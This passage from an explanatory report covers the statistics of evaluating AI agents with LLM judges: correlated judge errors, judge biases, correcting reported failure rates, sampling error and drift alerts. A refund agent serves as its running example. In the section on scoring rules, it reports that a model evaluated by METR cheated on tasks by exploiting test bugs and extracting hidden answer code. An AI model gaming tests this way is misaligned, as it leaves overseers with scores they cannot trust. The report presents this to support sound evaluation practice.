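Changing the judge can also alter the apparent size of an improvement. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) used three judges to compare its system for writing emotional support messages with simpler ones. In one comparison, its system won 75% of the time according to GPT-4o mini, 56% according to DeepSeek V4 Flash and 73% according to GLM 4.5 Air. When both systems were built on a different model, the figures were 62%, 83% and 86%. GPT-4o mini was the most favourable judge in the first case and the least favourable in the second, so subtracting a fixed amount from each judge's figures could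 not have made them agree. With every judge, the system still won more than half the time in all 17 comparisons.

Before switching judges, the shop could score the same stored replies with both the old judge and the new one. It would then know how much of the next change on its dashboard came from the switch.

### Why adding judges may not help

Using several judges and taking a majority vote seems an obvious way to reduce errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is

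$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

But judges often find the same cases difficult. Yang and colleagues use a model in which each case has its own probability $q$ that a judge will get it right. An easy case might have a $q$ near 1 and a misleading one a $q$ near 0. The values of $q$ follow a beta distribution with parameters

$$\alpha = ps, \qquad \beta = (1-p)s, \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

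Here $p$ is the judges' average accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. For a given case, a majority of three is right with probability $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 3q^2 - 2q^3$, so the accuracy over all cases depends on the averages of $q^2$ and $q^3$. With $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.7$, $s$ is about 0.429 and $\alpha$ about 0.343, which gives

$$E[q^2] = p^2 + \rho p(1-p) = 0.64 + 0.112 = 0.752$$

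$$E[q^3] = E[q^2] \times \frac{\alpha + 2}{s + 2} \approx 0.7255$$

$$3 \times 0.752 - 2 \times 0.7255 \approx 0.805$$

The majority is right 80.5% of the time, so two extra judges add half a percentage point instead of 9.6 points. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% |
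| 0.7 | 80.5% |
| 1 | 80.0% |

Yang and colleagues tested the model on panels made by sampling one judge several times. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independence had a median error of 7.8 percentage points, while those that allowed for correlation had a median error of 0.8 points. The measured correlations were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482.

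#### Panels of different models

Different models share many mistakes, though their mistakes should be more varied than those of one model sampled repeatedly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. This is close to the task of checking each claim in a faithfulness evaluation. Each of the 1,000 cases in the main test had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

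The errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

At this correlation, the effective number of independent votes cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however large the panel is. All nine judges were wrong on 51 cases, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, which is useful evidence but far from the near certainty that nine independent votes would provide.

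The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, barely above the 71.8% of its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison somewhat understates the value of panels, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify the best judge, and the best judge varied by dataset. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% accuracy in the main test, so the panel would still have helped a developer who otherwise had to choose a judge at random.

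*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the strongest models can share more of their errors than weaker ones. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation was 0.21 for ten judges built from five small open models, each with two prompts. Choosing judges from different providers did not solve this, since strong models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

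*SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels. It found a higher correlation within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34).

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Result of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | About equal to the best judge, or worse |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3%, compared with an average of 92% |
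| Hossain and colleagues, ten open-model judges | 0.21 | 3.5 | Less accurate than the average judge when ties count as errors |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 | Better than every single judge |

The effective number of judges measures how much independent information a panel contains, not how accurate it is. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five open ones, the effective number rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, a lower share than the three frontier models achieved. On a second dataset, about safe responses, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%. The shop would need labelled examples from its own application to find out which panel suits it.

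Shared errors also matter when a developer tests whether one system is better than another. If ten judges assess 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes but on only 100 pairs. In one such sample, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference when they treated every vote as independent (z = 2.03), but not when they treated each pair as one observation (z = 1.52). In up to 28% of their samples, the difference was significant only when votes were treated as independent.

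Some researchers have judges discuss their verdicts instead of voting. Yang and colleagues tried this for up to three rounds. When they paired the smallest Qwen3 model with a much stronger judge, accuracy rose by about 0.3 between the first round and the final decision. However, their software recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and did not count how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore have come from readable replies in later rounds rather than from the discussion.

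### Comparing judges with people

People also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree among themselves. According to Commey, the 2023 MT-Bench study found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two people label replies as good or bad, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases. A perfect judge would agree with each person 90% of the time, disagreeing only when that person is wrong.

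The corresponding limit on a judge's correlation with either of two equally reliable raters is the square root of the raters' correlation with each other. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the experts correlated with each other at 0.65 on single traces. If they were trying to measure the same quality and made independent errors, a perfect judge would correlate with each of them at about √0.65 = 0.81. The LLM judge's correlations with them were 0.59 and 0.72.

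The gap between judges and people varies by task. On PandaLM, Yang and colleagues' best judge had a kappa of 0.753 with human labels, compared with 0.920 between people. On Judge's Verdict, the judge's kappa was 0.620, compared with 0.562 between people. The judge may only have agreed more closely with a noisy set of labels than two people whose labels are also noisy agreed with each other. As the calculation shows, its higher kappa is therefore not evidence that it was better than a careful person.

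In SciIntBench, three people labelled 1,000 of the responses. Agreement with their consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.857 for the judge GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for the judge Claude Opus 4.7, within the range of 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of people. The two judges agreed more closely with each other than with the human consensus. Shared errors could explain this, but the two comparisons used different samples, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

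*MÖVE* argues that much of the disagreement between its judges is inherent in the task, citing earlier research in which people reached an alpha of 0.4 to 0.7 on similar judgments. That is plausible, but the reliability test compared the judges only with one another. The judges could agree among themselves as little as people do, but for different reasons.

People sometimes disagree about the standard itself, such as whether an unsupported delivery time makes the refund reply unfaithful. When two employees apply different rules and reach different verdicts, no judge can agree with both. If the shop wrote down which rule applies, its employees would probably agree with each other more often, and a judge following the same rule could then agree with them more often too.

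### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias occurs when the order of two answers affects which one the judge prefers. In Yang and colleagues' tests on LLMBar, swapping the answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of those from MiniMax models. The 14.7% figure came from M2.7, the newest release and one of the strongest judges in the study.

A verdict that changes with the order of the answers is right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge that changes 14.7% of its verdicts can therefore be right at most about 92.7% of the time (1 − 0.147/2), averaged over the two orders. Some judges are much less affected. Norman and colleagues measured an average position bias of 0.020 for three Anthropic models and 0.004 for Kimi K2.5, where 0 means no bias.

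The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders, but this doesn't always help. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that a position-swapping procedure lowered the accuracy of three models on misleading pairs by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that contradictory verdicts become ties, which are wrong whenever one answer is better. Position bias doesn't affect metrics that score one reply at a time, such as faithfulness, but it could affect the shop's results if the shop asked a judge to choose between replies from two versions of its agent.

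Results on length bias depend on how researchers measure it. Norman and colleagues found almost none in 21 judges, with values below 0.011 on MT-Bench. *Judging the Judges* added filler to answers and measured a preference for the longer version of 0.24 to 0.44 in three judges. GPT-4o was almost neutral, at −0.04, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. When the shorter answer was worse because it had been cut off, all five judges chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. If a judge rewards filler, a prompt change that only makes an agent's replies longer could raise the agent's scores.

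#### Whether judges favour their own answers

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that scores its own answers highly may simply have written good ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines the bias as the increase in the probability that a judge prefers an inferior answer when the judge wrote it, compared with when another model wrote a similarly inferior one.

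Magis-Bench shows why such a baseline matters. Gemini 3 Pro scored its own answers 0.62 points higher than the other three judges did, but it also scored Claude 4.5 Opus 0.68 points higher than they did and gave 19 of the 23 models their highest score. Pires and colleagues reasonably attribute its high score for itself to general leniency.

The same correction has the opposite effect for GPT-5.1. The model scored its own answers 0.22 points lower than the other judges did, but it scored the other four models in the top five between 0.55 and 0.79 points lower. Relative to its usual strictness, it favoured its own answers by nearly half a point. One model's results on 74 questions can't establish the cause, but the raw difference between a judge's score for itself and the other judges' scores could easily hide a preference of this size.

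Other recent tests found little or no self-preference. *MÖVE* found no significant self-preference after accounting for output quality. In SciIntBench, GPT-5.5 labelled OpenAI models' responses as refusals 0.98 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did, a barely significant difference. Clear criteria may leave less room for such preferences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges can also favour models from their own family or models that behave like them, so choosing a different judge from the same provider may not remove the bias.

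### Judging whole agent runs

Most of these studies tested judges on single answers. A judge of the refund agent would also have to follow the lookup, the choice of order and the payment. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, explains that an agent's run can have hundreds of steps and that the value of each step depends on the earlier ones. Its judges have to decide which subgoal a step serves, whether that subgoal is still feasible and whether the step makes progress.

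LLM judges have agreed fairly well with people on some full traces. For *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), three people graded 117 traces on six aspects of an agent's planning and actions. Krippendorff's alpha between people and the LLM judges was 0.77 on the development set and 0.74 on the test set. On the development set, kappa was 0.86 for tool selection but 0.64 for logical consistency, perhaps because tool calls leave more definite evidence than reasoning does.

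*ClawTrack* (2026) reports even closer agreement, with a kappa of 0.851 between Claude Opus 4.8 and the average of three experts. The judge scored single turns with the preceding trace as context, using written descriptions of each score level. The test covered only 50 turns, and high agreement was easier to reach because averaging the experts' scores removed some of their individual errors.

Detailed criteria also helped in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), where three psychologists scored 100 full runs. The LLM judge exactly matched the human score on 91.8% of 1,080 checklist items. When they differed, the judge most often gave full credit for a criterion that people considered only partly met. For the refund agent, that could mean full marks for a run that checked the policy but ignored one of its conditions.

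The choice of judge can matter more when the verdict covers a whole run. *iOSWorld* (2026) had people grade 128 attempts by a phone-operating agent and scored the same attempts with several LLM judges. Larger judges, and judges from the agent's own model family, did not agree better with people. GPT-5.4, which had a kappa of 0.51, passed only 20.3% of the attempts, while individual human graders passed between 36% and 50%.

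For a fair comparison, people and judges also need the same evidence. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received the judge's instructions, the criteria for success and a record of what each run had changed in the database. If the shop's employees could look up the customer's orders but the judge saw only the conversation, a disagreement over the toaster refund would reflect the missing data rather than the quality of the judge.

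The shop can also check the evidence a judge cites. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two judges scored 2,070 agent runs. For two of the metrics, the researchers accepted a score only after checking that the trace contained the tool calls and quotations the judge cited. This check would catch a judge that invented a policy lookup, but not one that misunderstood the result of a real lookup.

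## From individual scores to failure rates, alerts and release decisions

Suppose a judge labels 10,000 runs of the shop's refund agent as good or failed. The agent really fails in 2% of them. The judge catches 80% of the failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs (its false-flag rate).

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
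| Good runs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The dashboard shows a failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. Only 160 of the 650 flags are correct, so an employee who reviews the flagged runs will find nothing wrong with about three out of four.

Because good runs outnumber failures by 49 to 1, even a low false-flag rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones. A test on balanced data hides this problem. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check short texts explaining Netflix's recommendations. About 54% of the roughly 900 texts in the benchmark were failures, far more than in ordinary output, because the researchers needed enough failures to measure how many the judges caught. On such a mix, 95% of the flags from the shop's judge would be correct.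 Kong and colleagues warn that their benchmark results are not defect rates on live traffic.

Judge errors also make real improvements look smaller. If the shop halves its failure rate from 4% to 2%, the reported rate falls only from 8.0% to 6.5%. A change in the judge can also look like a change in the agent. If an update raises the judge's false-flag rate to 10%, the judge flags 980 good runs instead of 490, and the reported failure rate rises to 11.4% even though the agent hasn't changed.

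### Correcting a reported rate

If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards to the true failure rate. Let $r$ be the reported rate, $\theta$ the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-flag rate. The judge's flags come from failed runs and good runs, so

$$r = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{r - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.065 - 0.05}{0.80 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

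Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates from LLM judges. After the judge update, the shop has to use the new false-flag rate of 0.10, which again gives a corrected failure rate of (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02, or 2%. The old false-flag rate would give 8.5%.

The shop doesn't know $s$ and $f$ exactly. It has to estimate them by having people label some of the runs that the judge scored, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that includes it. Rewritten for failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

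$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_g} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_f}}{(s-f)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs the judge scored, and $m_g$ and $m_f$ are the numbers of good and failed runs that people labelled. Scoring more runs shrinks only the first term. The table shows the full version of the interval for the shop's judge alongside an ordinary interval based on human labels alone. Each interval comes from a procedure meant to capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples.

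| Evidence | 95% interval for the true failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 judged runs, with human labels for 200 good and 100 failed runs | 0% to 5.5% |
| 10,000 judged runs, with human labels for 2,000 good and 100 failed runs | 0.5% to 3.4% |
| No judge, with human labels for 300 random runs, 6 of them failed | 0.9% to 4.3% |

With 300 labels, the shop would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. The judge's false flags outnumber the real failures, so a small error in the estimated false-flag rate changes the result a lot. Lee and colleagues also find that human labels alone sometimes give a more precise estimate, depending on the judge's error rates and the true rate. The judge is still useful for finding individual failures, and a lower false-flag rate would make it more useful for estimating their frequency.

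Such a correction can depend on very few observed errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and corrected the results for 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs with known labels, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of the other 94. That is an error rate of 3.2% on the dissimilar pairs, but it is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%.

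#### When the correction fails

The correction divides by $s - f$, known as Youden's J. If a judge flags bad runs only slightly more often than good ones, J is close to zero, so small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the result.

The error rates must also apply to the runs that the shop wants to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that rates from a convenient sample can mislead if the important cases are harder to label. The shop could easily make this mistake by taking all its labelled failures from customer complaints, which cover only the failures customers notice. The judged runs must also be representative of the traffic, and traces kept because of an error or delay are not.

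*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ even between two models answering the same questions. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. If the shop changes its prompt and the new replies are longer, it needs human labels for the new replies before it can correct the estimates for both versions.

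Fiedler found that another method, prediction-powered inference, was more stable with weak judges. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. Suppose people find seven failures in 300 random runs (2.33%), while the judge flags 8.0% of those runs but 6.5% of all traffic. The sample apparently contained more suspicious runs than usual, so the method lowers the estimate by a fraction of the difference. With a fraction of 0.24, which is about the best choice for this judge, the result is

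$$2.33\% + 0.24 \times (6.5\% - 8.0\%) \approx 1.97\%$$

For the shop, this would narrow the interval from human labels by only about 10%. The labelled sample also has to resemble current traffic. Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the share of failures changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

No formula can correct the output of a check that doesn't respond to failures. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human review found 23 distinct defects. The judge may have noticed them. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and fixed assertions. For the defects in those notes, $s$ and $f$ were both zero, so the correction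 becomes 0/0. The shop could test for this kind of fault by sending a known bad run through the whole system and checking that an alert appears.

#### Errors in the human labels

People make mistakes too. Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 90% of failures and wrongly label 1% of good runs as failed. Among 10,000 runs with a true failure rate of 2%, they would label 278 as failed, of which 180 are real failures and 98 are good runs. If the judge's errors are independent of theirs, it flags about 149 of the 278, so its sensitivity appears to be 54% instead of 80%. The corrected failure rate is then 2.8%, the same rate the reviewers would have reported.

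*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to undo this distortion if the human error rates are known and the errors are independent. Independence is doubtful, because people and judges may overlook the same subtle failures.

In the study of the ordering agent, two people independently labelled 80 conversations. They agreed on 72 (kappa = 0.61), but one found 15 defective conversations and the other found nine. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect. A single reviewer's labels would therefore have made the agent look better than it was.

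### Sampling error, repeated runs and grouped cases

Before a release, the shop might run its agent on 100 test cases and find no failures. The textbook 95% interval is

$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

With $r = 0$, the textbook interval is 0 ± 0, which leaves no room for uncertainty, although an agent that fails 2% of the time would pass all 100 independent cases 13% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. The Wilson interval works better for small samples, and here it extends to 3.7%. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%, the shop would need at least 149 independent cases with no failures.

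#### Running the agent again

The agent may also pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation by running 12 combinations of model, agent software and temperature ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, for 60,000 runs. Automated tests decided whether each attempt succeeded, so no LLM judge contributed to the variation.

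The best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reliably reduce the differences. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run. It would solve 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The average matters most to a customer who asks once, while the last figure measures how often the agent is dependable.

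Suppose the refund agent always passes 80 of the shop's 100 cases and passes each of the other 20 half the time. Its average score is 90%, but two runs of the same version will differ by at least four points about 27% of the time. A developer who ran the test once before and once after a change that had no effect could easily conclude that it had helped or hurt. Averaging five runs of each version would cut the typical difference by more than half.

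*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between cases. For the refund agent, it is 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44, so more than half of the variance comes from differences between runs of the same case.

If an LLM judge does the scoring, its own inconsistency adds to the variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* reports a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6 across three repetitions of the whole test. When the judge scored the same runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Three repetitions give only rough estimates, but the judge was evidently a substantial source of the variation.

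#### Test cases that resemble each other

The shop might write ten refund scenarios and create ten versions of each by changing names and amounts. The resulting 100 cases provide much less information than 100 separate scenarios would, because an agent that misunderstands one version of a scenario will probably misunderstand the others.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with a small mathematics model. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten versions each, it was 9.2 points. If $V$ is the number of versions per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same template, the variance increases by a factor of roughly

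$$1 + (V-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.74 \approx 7.7$$

The 100 problems then give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. But templates are an extreme case. The typical correlation was only about 0.03 for programming tasks from the same code repository.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related cases as a group. These can still be too small when there are few groups. In Qiu's test with ten templates, intervals from a similar method, which resampled whole templates, contained the true score 85% of the time. Ordinary intervals widened using a correlation estimated from other questions contained it at least 93% of the time. The shop could estimate the correlation from earlier test results, but writing more scenarios would make the test itself more informative.

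### Choosing a threshold

When an evaluator returns a score, its sensitivity and false-flag rate depend on the pass mark. Suppose the shop's judge catches 80% of failures and flags 5% of good runs at a pass mark of 0.8, and that these rates rise to 90% and 15% at 0.9. In 10,000 runs, the judge catches 20 more failures at the higher mark and wrongly flags 980 more good runs. At $2 per review, the 1,000 extra reviews cost $2,000, so raising the mark is worthwhile only if a missed failure costs the shop more than $100.

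Sarmah and colleagues proposed a procedure for choosing the threshold in 2024. A team using it first decides how many errors of each kind it can accept. It then collects examples with known labels, and uses some of them to set the threshold and the rest to check it. Sarmah and colleagues tested the procedure on the faithfulness metrics of Ragas, DeepEval and a third library, UpTrain, all with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The examples came from HaluBench, a public dataset of answers that people had labelled as hallucinated or not.

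One of their methods looked for the threshold that would let a chosen share of the good answers pass:

| Target share of good answers that pass | Ragas | DeepEval | UpTrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 97.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.50, Ragas passed about 94% of the good answers in the test data. DeepEval passed only 81%, even at a threshold of 0.49. A team that switched from Ragas to DeepEval and kept its threshold at 0.50 would therefore have wrongly flagged about 20% of good answers instead of about 6%, although the answers and the judge model were the same.

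The bottom row shows that all three metrics needed a threshold of 0 to pass 97.5% of the good answers, and at that threshold every hallucinated answer also passes. Sarmah and colleagues tested another method, which could label an answer "undecided". When they required it to include the correct label 90% of the time, even its most decisive classifier left between 62% and 64% of answers undecided, so the scores often didn't contain enough information to pass or fail an answer reliably.

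These thresholds are based on the libraries as they were in 2024 and on data that excludes many difficult cases. Sarmah and colleagues removed answers that Ragas or UpTrain did not score, leaving 7,703 of 9,616. A team using the procedure today would need a rule for missing scores as well as a threshold, and should fix both before seeing the new version's results, as Zhu and Zhang did with their stability requirements.

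### When the scoring rule matters more than sampling error

Confidence intervals describe uncertainty under one scoring rule. They don't show whether another reasonable rule would give a very different result. For example, in June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

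The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent software. Its estimate depended heavily on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
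|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Both alternative estimates are far above the upper end of the standard method's interval, so the choice of rule changed the result by more than that interval would suggest. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

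The refund agent could present the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it issues the right refund in 95 of 100 test cases, but in ten of those it never checked the policy. The success rate is 85% if those ten count as failures, 94% if the shop discards them and 95% if they count as successes. More test cases would make each figure more precise, but the shop would still have to decide whether the test measures correct payments or compliance with its procedure. It should also report how many cases depend on that decision.

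### Alerts and drift

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 runs a day and the shop wants an alert when quality falls. With the original judge, the shop expects about 65 flags a day, with a standard deviation of about 8, so it sets the alert at 81 flags, two standard deviations above the average. This alert is much more sensitive to changes in the judge than to changes in the agent. If the agent's true failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the expected number of flags rises only to 80, and the alert has slightly less than an even chance of going off on any given day. The judge update that doubled the false-flag rate would produce about 114 flags a day and almost certainly set it off.

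Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Even when nothing has changed, each day has about a 2.3% chance of reaching 81 flags, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is about 50%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a more extreme case by repeating a standard significance test after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

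#### Separating the judge from the agent

Li's remedy is to have the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals. Because the examples and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the scores has to come from the judge. To limit false alarms from repeated checking, the method places a running bet that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the bet has at most a 5% chance of ever growing to 20 times the original stake, however often someone checks.

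A second monitor tracks the live scores. If it raises an alarm, the method waits for a set number of further items to see whether the fixed examples also trigger an alarm. In 60 runs where the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified the judge as the cause every time. When the change was a stricter scoring prompt, it was right in 110 of 120 runs. The runs covered only these two judge changes, and others could be harder to detect. The method also attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms occur close together, so it can miss a simultaneous decline in the application.

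The shop can use a simpler version of this check whenever it changes the judge, the scoring prompt or the evaluation tool:

1. Store a few hundred traces with human labels, including clear failures, good runs and borderline cases. Keep everything the judge needs, such as the text of the refund policy at the time.
2. Before the change, score the traces several times to learn how much the verdicts normally vary.
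3. After the change, send the same traces through the complete evaluation process, including the software that selects fields and reads the judge's reply.
4. Compare the verdicts trace by trace, and calculate the sensitivity and false-flag rate again.
5. If they have moved, review the threshold, update the correction and mark the change on the dashboard.

Comparing the two judges' verdicts trace by trace makes the check more sensitive. Suppose the old judge flagged 10 of 200 good traces and the new one flags 20, with 12 traces gaining a flag and two losing one. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The shop should also repeat the check on a schedule to catch unannounced model changes.

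Stable scores on the stored traces rule out a large change in how the judge treats similar runs, but they don't explain why the live failure rate rose. Rerunning the agent on fixed requests can narrow down the cause:

| Check | What stays the same | Likely cause if the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore stored traces | Requests and replies | Judge, scoring prompt or evaluation tool |
| Rerun the agent on fixed requests | Requests and evaluator | Agent, its model or its tools |
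| Compare live failure rates | Agent and evaluator, if the first two checks found no change | Customers' requests |

A fixed set of traces gradually becomes less representative. If the shop starts selling furniture, its stored traces about kettles won't show how the judge handles delivery damage to a sofa. To address this problem, Netflix had people label about 300 new texts each week during its experiments. Kong and colleagues used the labels to check whether the judges were agreeing less with people, and added the labels to the benchmark. The shop could also label a small random sample each week and keep the original traces unchanged for comparisons over time.

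## What these measurements can support in oversight and regulation

A company's compliance staff, an outside auditor or a public authority may use traces and scores to decide whether an AI system is working acceptably. Suppose a consumer protection agency asks the shop about its refund agent. The shop might make any of four claims in reply:

| Claim | Example | What the tools supply | What else the claim needs |
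|---|---|---|---|
| An event occurred | The agent refunded order K-2270 on 3 March | A span for the refund call | A record from outside the application, such as the payment company's |
| A failure rate lies within a range | Between 0.5% and 3.4% of runs failed in March | A judge's verdicts on stored runs | A definition of failure, a representative sample and human labels |
| Something caused a failure | The agent picked the wrong order because the two numbers looked alike | A trace with the agent's inputs and its choice | Repeated runs with and without the suspected cause |
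| The system is safe enough for a stated use | The agent can issue refunds of up to $100 without approval | Evidence for the other claims | A limit on acceptable harm, tests of rare cases and misuse, and a way to stop the agent |

### From an event to a judgment of safety

The easiest claim to support is that a single event happened, because the shop can check a span against the payment company's records or a recording by the operating system. Showing that something never happened is much harder. To support a claim that its agent never issued a refund without reading the policy, the shop needs complete traces of every run, and a 1% sample would not be enough.

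When the shop reports a failure rate, it should give the corrected estimate and its interval, not the share of runs the judge flagged. It also has to say what it counted, such as runs or conversations. If a customer writes three times before getting the right refund, the shop could record two failures in three runs or no failures in one conversation.

A cause inferred from a trace is a hypothesis until the shop tests it by rerunning the agent. Even then, the result explains only one failure. To claim that similar order numbers cause most wrong refunds, the shop would have to test a sample of those refunds, or change how the agent displays order numbers and measure whether wrong refunds become rarer.

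Whether the agent is safe enough depends on what it does. A failure rate of 2% might be acceptable for $39 refunds that staff can reverse, but not for an agent that adjusts doses of medicine. Evaluation tools can't determine how much harm is acceptable, so someone has to decide that.

Rare failures also require far more evidence than most test sets contain. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the shop needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

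$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that the agent meets a limit of one failure in 10,000 runs, the shop would need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and would have to recognise every failure. With the judge from the previous section, which catches 80% of failures, the shop would need about 37,000 runs. The judge would wrongly flag about 1,900 of them, and people would have to review every flag. The calculation assumes that future customers resemble past ones, so it doesn't cover someone who tries to trick the agent.

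### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes logging duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit assessment and biometric identification. The refund agent would almost certainly fall outside this category. But suppose the shop also buys an agent that screens job applications. The Act calls the company that sells this agent the provider and the shop the deployer. Four articles matter most for their records:

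| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to its instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
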